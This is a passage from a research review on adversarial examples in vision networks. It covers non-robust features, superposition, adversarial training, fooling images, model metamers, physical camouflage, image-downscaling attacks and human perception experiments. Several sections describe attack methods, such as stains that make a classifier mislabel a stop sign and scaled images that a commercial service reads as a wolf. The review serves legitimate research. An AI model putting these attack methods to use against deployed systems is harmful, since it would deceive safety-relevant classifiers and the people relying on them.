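If non-robust features are real properties of cats, a network should be able to learn from them without labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three training methods that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to respond alike to two altered versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion training, it removes added noise. They used each method to train networks on pictures that held only the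 robust or only the non-robust features extracted from classifiers trained with labels. They then added a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how much it had learned about the categories.

Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on ordinary pictures, then took the lowest ratio across the methods. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Perturbations transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, much like a meaningless mark added to every picture of a category.

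The experiment shows that non-robust features are less widely useful than robust ones. It doesn't refute the original claim, which was only that they predict the labels of ordinary photographs. A network that fills in missing patches can ignore a faint pattern that contributes little to the picture, however well the pattern predicts the word "cat". Somebody also has to add a meaningless mark to a photograph, whereas photographs of cats already contain the non-robust features. This doesn't settle whether those features are properties of cats or artefacts of how people collected the photographs.

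### Features that share units

Two recent papers locate much of the weakness in how a network stores its features. A layer with 512 units can represent more than 512 features if each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity and the directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. The cost is interference, because activating one feature slightly activates or suppresses others. If *a*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j*, a later layer that looks for this feature reads

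*a*ⱼ + the sum over all other features of (strength × overlap with *j*)

On ordinary pictures most features are inactive, so the sum stays small. An attacker can make it large by raising many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.1, the reading for "cat" rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied superposition, the storing of more features than a network has units. Their small networks had to store up to 100 features in 20 units. The networks that packed in more features were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks made them pack in fewer. Gorton and Lewis had no way to measure superposition directly, or to change it, in a network of ordinary size such as ResNet-18. They instead trained a second network to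 rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. This worked better on versions of ResNet-18 that had learned to resist perturbations, which they take as an indirect sign of less superposition.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues used artificial data so that they could calculate an input's true category after any change. When the network had as many units as categories, it stored the categories without overlap, and all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed. With fewer units, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. Whether an attack on one network also fooled another depended on whether the two had arranged their features alike. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were independent and each network formed its own arrangement, and 98%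 of the time when strong correlations in the data forced the same arrangement on every network.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers on real photographs. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the categories. For CIFAR-10 networks that squeezed ten categories through two units, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. It dropped to 0.16 with ten units, which is more typical, since CIFAR-10 networks normally have far more units than categories. A common training setting that keeps weights small can restore the effect without a bottleneck, but only at high strengths. Interference is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim that it is necessary, and in ordinary networks it may be a secondary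 cause.

If the interference account is right, people's inability to read a perturbation is weak evidence about the features behind it. These could be recognisable features such as wheels, fur and ears, and the perturbation would still look like noise because it slightly changes hundreds of unrelated ones at once. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference also explains the relabelling experiment, because the second network learned from jumbled traces of useful features, but their experiments don't test this.

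### Training against perturbations

The most direct remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on the attacks. Each step searches for the perturbation within epsilon that most increases the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed picture, keeping the original label. This gives the network information that the labels alone don't contain, namely that all pictures within epsilon of a photograph should get the same label.

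Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training on handwritten digits. The network's error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although it was still highly confident in its wrong answers. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or higher. Random noise almost never aligns with the network's weights, so training on it does little to reduce errors on perturbations that do.

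Crawford and colleagues report the following accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks at different values of epsilon.

| Training | No perturbation | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary, on "robust" pictures | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about six points. If non-robust features do predict the labels, some loss is expected, because the network has to stop using useful information.

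The last row is for a repeat of another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to a picture of, for example, a particular cat. The new picture, labelled "cat", should contain only the features that network used. Networks given ordinary training on such pictures were harder to fool than usual, which Ilyas and colleagues took as evidence that the vulnerability to small pixel changes comes partly from the data.

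But this protection is weak. It almost disappears at 8/255 in the table, and Li and colleagues found only 3.5% accuracy at 4/255 with a stronger attack. Crawford and colleagues found that most of the perturbations that fooled such a network at 8/255 also affected its copies, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features again from pictures meant to contain none. They conclude that a set of pictures doesn't determine which features a network will use, because there are many ways to compute a useful answer from the same pixels.

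Adversarial training also changes what researchers see inside a network. The gradient of an ordinary network, displayed as a picture, usually looks like noise. In an adversarially trained network, it tends to follow the parts of the object that a person would point to. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed something similar in the weights of their digit network, which became more localised and easier to interpret after adversarial training.

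Ilyas and colleagues derive this effect in a simple mathematical model. The most accurate linear classifier for two bell-shaped clusters with independent measurements weights each measurement by the difference between the cluster averages divided by the variance. Suppose cats and dogs differ by 1 in a visible measurement with a variance of 1, and by 0.1 in a faint one with a variance of 0.01. The weights are 1 and 10, so the gradient points mainly along the faint measurement, where the animals hardly differ to the eye. Robust training acts roughly as if every measurement had extra variance. If it added 1 to both variances, the weights would become 0.5 and about 0.1, and the gradient would point mainly along the visible measurement.

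The gradient of an adversarially trained network looks meaningful because the network has stopped using much of what people can't see. This happened because its makers chose epsilon, the limit on pixel changes during training, with human vision in mind. An ordinary network still uses those features, so a method that produces an equally clean picture of how it works has probably left some of them out. Ilyas and colleagues argue more generally that no explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people while the network relies on non-robust features.

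### Shapes that appear after averaging

People may be able to recognise more in perturbations than a single example suggests. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 270 networks with ten slightly noisy copies of each of 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. This largely cancelled the noise that differed between networks, and what remained often had the shape of the object, such as the outline of a shark.

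People who saw only the averaged perturbations, with the contrast increased, chose the right category out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% expected from guessing. At an epsilon of 0.02, the averaged perturbations reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while ordinary perturbations from a single network reduced it only to 63.3%. When Menn and colleagues applied only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%. The part outside the outline covered a larger area but left accuracy between 61% and 69%.

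These networks clearly respond to the region that people would call the object. But the test counts everything inside the outline as recognisable, including any faint texture that means nothing to a viewer. The average also doesn't show what any one network uses. When Menn and colleagues gave single-network perturbations to another network to classify, it did no better than chance.

The recognisable shapes also came mainly from attacks that aimed only to make the right answer less likely. The easiest way to do that is to subtract some of the object from the picture, so the perturbation to a shark unsurprisingly looks like a faint negative of a shark. The relabelling experiment used attacks with a chosen target, and its evidence is weaker. When the target was a close relative, the averages showed sensible changes. A hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest, and a Siamese cat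 pushed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and clearer stripes. For unrelated pairs, such as a car and a snake, the networks' perturbations tended to cancel out. Menn and colleagues suggest that there are many ways to make a car more like a snake, and that different networks find different ones.

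## Fooling images, matched images and camouflage

The limit epsilon is meant to keep an altered picture looking the same to people. Without this limit, researchers can build pictures that look meaningless to people but that the network still labels confidently, or they can change what a picture shows without changing the network's label.

### Patterns that networks label with confidence

A fooling image looks meaningless to people, but a network classifies it with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made such images by artificial evolution. Their program kept the highest-scoring picture found so far for each category. At each step it picked one of these pictures, changed it at random and ran the network on the result. The new picture replaced the current best in any category where it scored higher.

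They stored the pictures in two ways. In one, every pixel had its own number and changed independently, which produced something like television static. In the other, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, so one change could affect the whole picture and produce stripes, symmetry or repeated shapes. Visitors to a website had already used such formulas to breed pictures that both people and networks recognised, so the second method could have produced recognisable objects.

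A network trained on handwritten digits gave both static and patterned pictures a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 rounds of evolution. The ImageNet network was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence reached only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although it gave pictures for 45 categories at least 99%. For patterned pictures, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs.

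The patterns often contain features of the category. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated features, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that the network relied more on small and medium-sized details than on an object's overall structure, since no real remote control has so many rows of buttons.

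The network also has to divide its confidence among 1,000 categories, so a score of 99% shows that the picture fits "baseball" much better than the other 999, but not that it fits "baseball" well. Pictures evolved for dog and cat categories got lower scores. One explanation Nguyen and colleagues offer is that a pattern that suits one breed usually suits related breeds too.

To make the digit network harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues added a category for meaningless pictures and retrained the network with the fooling images in that category. The retrained network recognised those images, but evolution produced new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. Some images also fooled a second network, which classified them with at least 99.99% confidence, while others fooled only the network they had evolved on. Nguyen and colleagues relied on their own judgement that people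 wouldn't recognise the pictures. Later researchers tested that judgement on viewers.

### Pictures that match a network's internal response

A fooling image matches a photograph only in the final score. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, compared networks with people at earlier stages too. In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. A model metamer is a picture built to produce the same internal response in a network as a given natural image. Feather and colleagues made and tested them as follows:

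1. They ran the network on a photograph and recorded the response at one stage.
2. They ran it on a picture of random noise and measured how far the response at that stage was from the first one.
3. They adjusted the pixels to reduce this difference, following its gradient as an attacker follows the gradient of the error.
4. They repeated this until the responses nearly matched. The match had to be much closer than for random pairs of photographs, and the network had to put both pictures in the same category.
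5. They showed people the result and asked them to choose one of 16 categories.

Every later stage works only from the matched stage's output, so it also responds the same way to a photograph and its metamer. If the network discards only differences that don't matter to people, a metamer of a cat photograph should still look like a cat.

Feather and colleagues tested ten networks trained to recognise objects, five of them on datasets larger than ImageNet. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from each later stage, and by the end their accuracy was near chance (one in 16, or about 6%). Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. The networks classified their own metamers about as well as the photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so labels alone can't explain why people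 failed to recognise the late-stage metamers.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size didn't. People still recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs. Resistance to attack doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted perturbations better didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks that resisted attacks about equally well. People recognised metamers much more often when they came from the network that smoothed its internal responses before reducing their resolution.

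Feather and colleagues gave the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet50 to other networks, which, like people, generally failed to recognise them. Across 219 stages of the various networks, the metamers that people recognised were largely the ones that other networks recognised. Much of the mismatch between people and networks therefore comes from quirks of individual networks rather than from a general difference between the two.

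Every person may have similar quirks. Nobody can check, because building a metamer for someone's visual system would require access to all its internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design removed some of the networks' quirks, so a recognition system doesn't need them. This suggests that people could see without such quirks, but it isn't evidence that human vision lacks them.

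A failure on this test is also easier to interpret than a pass. A network that merely copied its input from stage to stage would pass, since its only metamer would be the photograph itself. A failure shows that people can't recognize some pictures that produce the same internal response as the photograph, but not how common such pictures are, because the search starts from noise and may not find a typical example.

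### Large changes that leave the answer alone

A network can also ignore a change that people consider decisive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that makes this easy to see because it can run backwards. It turns a picture with 150,528 values into a list of 150,528 numbers without losing any information. The first 1,000 numbers are the category scores, and the other 149,528 have no effect on the answer.

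Jacobsen and colleagues used a network that can run backwards, turning the numbers it produces back into a picture. For many pairs of ImageNet pictures, they combined the 1,000 category scores from one picture with all the other numbers from the second, then ran the network backwards. If the scores come from a photograph of a cat and the other numbers from a photograph of a dog, the resulting picture looks like the dog photograph, but the network gives it exactly the cat photograph's score in every category. The network's error rate on ordinary pictures was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a well-known design. They got nearly the same effect on ResNet152, which can't run backwards, by adjusting pixels until the scores matched.

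They blame the usual measure of error. It rewards a network for extracting enough information to predict the label, so once a few features are enough, the network gains little by using the others. Their alternative trains a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers and penalises the main network when the second classifier succeeds.

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that such a picture can reveal too little sensitivity or too much, depending on which photograph it is compared with. Comparing it with the cat photograph shows that the network ignored a complete change of animal. But it is also an adversarial image in the familiar sense when compared with the dog photograph, because it still looks like a dog and the network's answer has changed.

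Reducing one of the two failures can worsen the other. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer for 87% of the test digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. They altered digits by hand within that limit, and for 88% of them most viewers agreed that the picture now showed a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered pictures and on 60% of pictures altered by a program.

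The guarantee was mathematically sound, but the answer it protected was wrong for these pictures. A smaller epsilon would avoid some of these errors but leave the classifier open to other changes that don't alter what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues show why no simple measure of distance can solve this for photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change the pixels by the same total amount as adding noise that leaves the bird clearly visible. They prove that it would be as hard to construct a measure that always places pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things as it would be to construct a perfect classifier.

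Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual rule for perturbations by requiring a change of at least a certain size that left the network's original, correct answer the same. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 pictures altered for one network, a ResNet-18. Size refers to the whole change, not a limit for each pixel. The last column gives the second network's results when Borji added random noise of the same size instead.

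| Size of change | Original network | People | Second network | Second network, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 64% | 15% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The human results come from five people, with only 12 judgements at the largest size. Viewers could answer "cannot tell", and did so 83% of the time at that size, whereas the network always had to pick a category. Some viewers might have guessed correctly if forced to choose. Still, a fall from 85% to 8% is too large to be due to chance.

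The second network recognised the altered pictures more often than pictures with equally strong noise, so the changes preserved some of what identifies the object in these tiny pictures. The result reversed on larger ImageNet photographs, where CLIP, the vision-language model, recognised 33% of the most heavily altered pictures and 61% of those with equally strong noise. The changes also became more specific to one network, as with metamers. At a moderate size of change on ImageNet, a second network still recognised only 10% of the pictures correctly.

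Adversarial training didn't help. Borji tested an adversarially trained network that withstood 45% of ordinary small-perturbation attacks, but its answer didn't change on any of the heavily altered pictures. This makes sense, because adversarial training doesn't teach a network when its answer should change.

### Patterns that pass for dirt or decoration

An attacker who wants to alter a real object can't rely on faint perturbations, because a camera may not pick them up. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, used large changes and disguised them as something ordinary. They replaced the limit on pixel changes with a measure of visual style, which compares the colours and textures of the altered area with those of a reference picture. They searched for a pattern that changed the classifier's answer and resembled, for example, rust or snow. They varied the angle, size,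 colour and background during the search so that the pattern would still work when photographed.

In one example, stains on a stop sign made a classifier mislabel it. In others, the pattern was outside the object. For example, changes to posters on a wall made the classifier label a minivan parked in front of the wall as a traffic light. Duan and colleagues also printed patterns and photographed them from various angles, and a logo on a sports shirt led to the answer "Irish terrier". They tested only classifiers and left detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them, to future work.

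In the study, 130 people gave 1,953 answers about whether individual pictures looked natural. They judged 80.7% of the camouflaged pictures natural, compared with 77.3% of pictures with small perturbations (epsilon of 16/255) and 19.0% of pictures with a conspicuous patch. The camouflage looked about as natural as a perturbation that is hard to see. The study didn't include unaltered photographs, so it doesn't show how often people would have judged those unnatural.

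People can see this kind of camouflage clearly. They recognise the stop sign and dismiss the stains as irrelevant, as they would be on an ordinary sign. A viewer looking for the cause of the network's mistake could look at the stains and rule them out.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

Most networks accept pictures of only one size, so software shrinks larger pictures first. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, exploited this step by making a picture that looks like a sheep at full size and like a wolf after shrinking. A commercial Baidu image service labelled one such picture "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

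The simplest way to shrink a picture, called nearest neighbour, copies one original pixel for each pixel of the small picture and discards the rest. Reducing a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 keeps 1% of its pixels. If those pixels show a wolf and the other 99% show a sheep, people looking at the full-size picture see a sheep with a little speckling.

In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to the way many shrinking methods sample pixels. These methods compute each new pixel by averaging the original pixels within a small window, then move the window along to compute the next. If the step is longer than the window is wide, they skip the pixels in between. With a window two pixels wide and steps of ten, they use at most 2 × 2 pixels from each 10 × 10 block, or 4% of the picture. A method that averaged the whole block would give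 each pixel only 1% of the weight, and an attacker would have to change so many pixels that people would notice. Quiring and colleagues' own defence cleans up the pixels that the shrinking method is about to use.

The network is correct in this case, because the reduced image it receives clearly shows a wolf. A person looking at that image would call it a wolf too. A comparison between people and networks can be misleading if people judge the original file while the network gets the reduced version.

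### Animals and figures that blend into a scene

Natural camouflage also makes animals hard for people to find, so researchers need human judgements to measure how well it works. *SeamCam* (2026) introduced a computed score for how hard a camouflaged animal is to spot. When people compared pairs of pictures, the score matched their judgements about 79% of the time. An earlier score matched them about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

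Hidden figures are different because people usually find them. An image generator can draw a village or a forest so that its light and dark areas also form a word or an animal. *GestaltBench*, a test by Pu, Sun and colleagues (November 2026), compared 11 vision-language models with seven people on such pictures and on other puzzles that require combining scattered parts into a whole.

| Task | People | Best model |
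|---|---|---|
| Animal hidden in a scene | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Word hidden in a scene | 82.9% | 8.4% |
| Phrase hidden in a scene | 88.6% | 17.5% |
| Animal drawn with typed characters | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Animal reduced to sparse black and white contours | 71.4% | 88.2% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 66.4% | 29.7% |

The models could usually recognise animals in ordinary photographs, naming them 78% of the time on average. They could also recognise animals from outlines. All 11 scored above 50% on the sparse contours, and the best one beat the human average. Pu and colleagues suggest that removing the texture makes the shape easier to isolate. But in the hidden-animal pictures, the models described the visible scene well and missed the animal.

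Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-4o named 47% of the animals drawn with typed characters, while GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, named fewer than 1%. Each model had only one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't shrink or blur a picture before answering.

The size of the human advantage is uncertain. Seven people answered 60 questions each, giving 35 answers per task. Pu and colleagues also removed pictures in which people couldn't recognise the target, and kept only 60% of the hidden-animal pictures they generated. The test therefore favours human vision, but that selection can't explain why models score so low on the pictures that remain.

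Part of the explanation is scale. People often see a hidden word when they squint or step back, because the fine details of the scene disappear and the large light and dark areas remain. *SemVink* (2025) imitated stepping back by shrinking the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels. Models that had recognised 0% to 5.36% of the hidden text and objects at the original size recognised 91% to 100% in the smaller pictures.

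Shrinking doesn't work as well when the figure is faint. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) created 6,000 pictures with figures hidden at three strengths and tested a fairly small vision-language model on them. The model named 6.3% of the hidden outlines in the original pictures, 19.4% after shrinking, and 33.3% when it also received versions with the fine detail filtered out. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the hidden pattern, and the model named 60.2% of the outlines from the reconstructions. But the reconstruction network had partly learned features specific to one image generator. On pictures made with a different tool for hiding patterns, the score fell to 4.8%, below the 22.6% from filtering.

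They also tested a method from *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) that produces seven altered views of each picture. The model named the outline correctly in at least one view for 45.1% of the pictures, but the most common answer across the seven views was right for only 19.4%. So at least one view often revealed the figure, but the model had no reliable way to choose that view.

Hidden words are easier to read partly because readers can guess them. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled versions of the same letters, accuracy fell by 23 to 35 percentage points, depending on the method. Part of that drop may come from the new arrangement of the letters.

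The background can also be the obstacle when the figure consists of dots. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "car" for a plant pot hidden among dots but chose the right answer once the background dots were removed. This is a single example, but it fits the results with shrinking.

People's success also depends on what they know about the task. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025), people who didn't know that pictures might contain hidden words noticed about 70% of one kind. Four others, told to look for them, found 97%. A fair comparison therefore has to give people and models the same hint. Pu and colleagues did this with three of their models, using the same 60 questions that two of the participants had answered. The models scored 18% to 30%, and the two people averaged 67%.

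## What happens when people are shown adversarial images

Experiments that show people adversarial and fooling images seem to conflict, partly because the researchers asked different questions and counted the answers differently.

### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

People classify a clear photograph of a cat almost perfectly, so a change that slightly biases them towards "dog" might not affect their answers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore gave 38 people so little time that they made mistakes even on ordinary photographs. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random high-contrast patterns. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons to choose between labels such as "cat" or "dog", "spider" or "snake", or "broccoli" or "cabbage".

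The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the parts of the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. The limit on the change to any pixel value (epsilon) was 32/255, large enough for people to notice on the screen.

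People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals, but any visible noise could have this effect when people only glimpse a picture. So the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. The upright versions succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to make the perturbations, while the flipped versions succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright versions than with the flipped ones, although the difference was marginal for spiders and snakes.

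An upright perturbation might still cause more errors because it covers the parts of the animal that people need to recognise it. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues included trials on which neither answer was right. For example, they perturbed a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. Hiding parts of the aeroplane shouldn't make people favour either animal, yet they chose the targeted category more than half the time in all three groups.

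The effect on people was small compared with the effect on networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design in which upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over flipped ones. With unlimited time, people still misclassified 13.5% of the cat and dog images with upright perturbations and 8.9% of those with flipped ones. The researchers concede that covered details may explain part of the original result.

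### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess the answers. Most of their experiments used fooling images, including 48 of the patterned ones that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved.

When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose between the network's label for an image and a random one, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. This may have been easy, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. They then offered the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and 91% of people still picked the first choice more often than chance. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of people matched the network's label more often than chance. So did 90% of a separate group that wasn't told about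 a machine and only had to say what each picture was.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated average agreement from the same data. The table shows both measures.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned image: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned image: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
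| Patterned image: guess the network's answer from 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned image: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: match one of eight to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digit: choose among the nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a patch of noise in the corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D object with an altered texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

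Zhou and Firestone's percentage and the average agreement are both correct, but they measure different things. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of the people with exactly one. If every participant had matched the network on five of the 48 pictures, this method would have given 100%, while average agreement would have been about 10%.

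The count also has a high floor. Dujmović and colleagues worked out the result for blindfolded participants. The probability of exactly one match is

48 × (1/48) × (47/48)⁴⁷ ≈ 0.372

and the probability of two or more is about 0.264. The method would therefore count 0.264 + 0.372/2 ≈ 45% of blindfolded people as agreeing with the network. The reported 88% and 90% are well above this, so the agreement is real and most people share it. But it's weak, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the pictures.

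An average of 10% is still five times what guessing would produce. Much of that agreement came from a few pictures, including one that looks like a chain-link fence. Other pictures had features that fit the network's label but also many other labels, such as the repeating rectangles in the "computer keyboard". For at least three quarters of the pictures, the label that people chose most often wasn't the network's. Zhou and Firestone had found that the network's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the pictures, compared with 10.4% by chance. People could evidently narrow down the options even when they didn't choose the network's label.

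Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the alternatives. A network labelled one picture, which contains a bright orange curve, "volcano". They offered people "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could include such a curve. Across ten pictures with alternatives chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random.

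Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen alternatives that they thought looked like the picture. However, the network could choose from all 1,000 categories, including those alternatives, and still gave its label more than 99% confidence. Something in the pixels led it to single out a volcano, which people didn't do from what they saw in the picture.

The choice of pictures mattered just as much. For each of the same ten categories, other viewers had picked the fooling images that looked most and least like the category. Participants agreed with the network well above chance on the closest matches and below chance on the poorest, though the network was equally confident about both. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images, and people did no better than chance on any of them. Using images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks did not help either.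 When the alternatives were chosen to fit the picture, agreement on these images was slightly below chance.

None of these tasks had a "cannot tell" button like Borji's, so the results mix recognition with lucky guesses. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised most of the objects. They compare the pictures to a cloud that looks like a dog but that nobody would mistake for one. Networks also have to pick a label, so they can't draw that distinction either. On this reading, people and networks pick up some of the same resemblances, but that doesn't mean they recognise objects in the same way.

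The two groups disagree more sharply about perturbations that nobody can see. Zhou and Firestone argue that people may miss these because of the limits of their eyes, so the failure is weak evidence of how they recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that many attacks work through changes people see clearly, such as an odd colour or pose. They also point out that the same algorithm produced both the images people could partly read and the ones they couldn't. Their reply works well for attacks with visible changes, but it doesn't rule out Zhou and Firestone's explanation for the faintest perturbations.

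### Faint perturbations and unlimited time

To test faint perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and asked which looked more like a given category. The photograph's content was the same in both versions, so it couldn't determine the answer. Epsilon was 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments, and each experiment addresses a limitation of another.

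- In Experiment 2, the researchers perturbed a photograph of a cat to make it more cat-like to the networks in one version and less cat-like in the other. The question is natural, but people might have chosen the more cat-like version just because the perturbation sharpened it or blurred the other one.
- In Experiment 3, they perturbed a photograph of something else towards "cat" and compared it with a version in which the same perturbation was mirrored left to right. Both versions contain the same amount and kind of noise, so neither can explain a preference. A perturbation may still be easier to see in its proper place than when mirrored. A follow-up experiment found that the unmirrored versions did look more distorted, but that this didn't account for people's choices.
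- In Experiment 4, they perturbed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picked the clearer or the more distorted version would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, and so score 50% overall. The weakness is that it's odd to ask which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat.

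In all three experiments, people leaned towards the answer the networks predicted. This bias was detectable even at an epsilon of 2/255, and it grew with epsilon. People still classified single pictures with few mistakes, even at 16/255, so the perturbations rarely changed what they thought the pictures showed.

The bias was much smaller in people than in a neural network. In Experiment 4, at an epsilon of 2/255, people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If a perturbation decides the answer on a share *p* of trials and the viewer guesses on the rest, the predicted picture will be chosen on *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 of them. On this model, the perturbation decided about 4% of the human answers and 71% of the network's. Inattentive viewers would pull the human figure towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider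 this a minor factor.

The researchers also compared a convolutional network with a transformer. Perturbations from both networks biased people's choices by similar amounts, 51.5% and 52.5%. When people saw one image perturbed by each network, with both perturbations aimed at the same category, they tended to choose the transformer's. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the strength of those edges. Since two such different designs both predicted human choices, the researchers attribute the shared bias to statistical patterns in natural images rather than to any similarity between the structure of the networks and that of the brain.

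That conclusion fits the idea that some perturbations carry real information about categories. But a bias of two percentage points that appears only when people have no other basis for choosing doesn't mean that they normally use that information.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people far more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. They limited the overall size of the perturbation to 30, on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a picture, this is

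30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20/255 for each value. People can still recognise photographs with random noise of that size.

When the perturbation came from an adversarially trained network and was designed only to make the right answer less likely, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When it targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network of the same design had almost no effect. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal didn't work either, so a trace of that animal isn't enough to change people's answers.

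The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing doesn't explain the result. People were still harder to mislead than the networks. To cause the same disruption, a perturbation had to be about twice as large for people as for a second network trained in the same way.

This is consistent with the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found with other networks, because their side-by-side comparison can detect a bias too small to change anyone's answer to a single picture.

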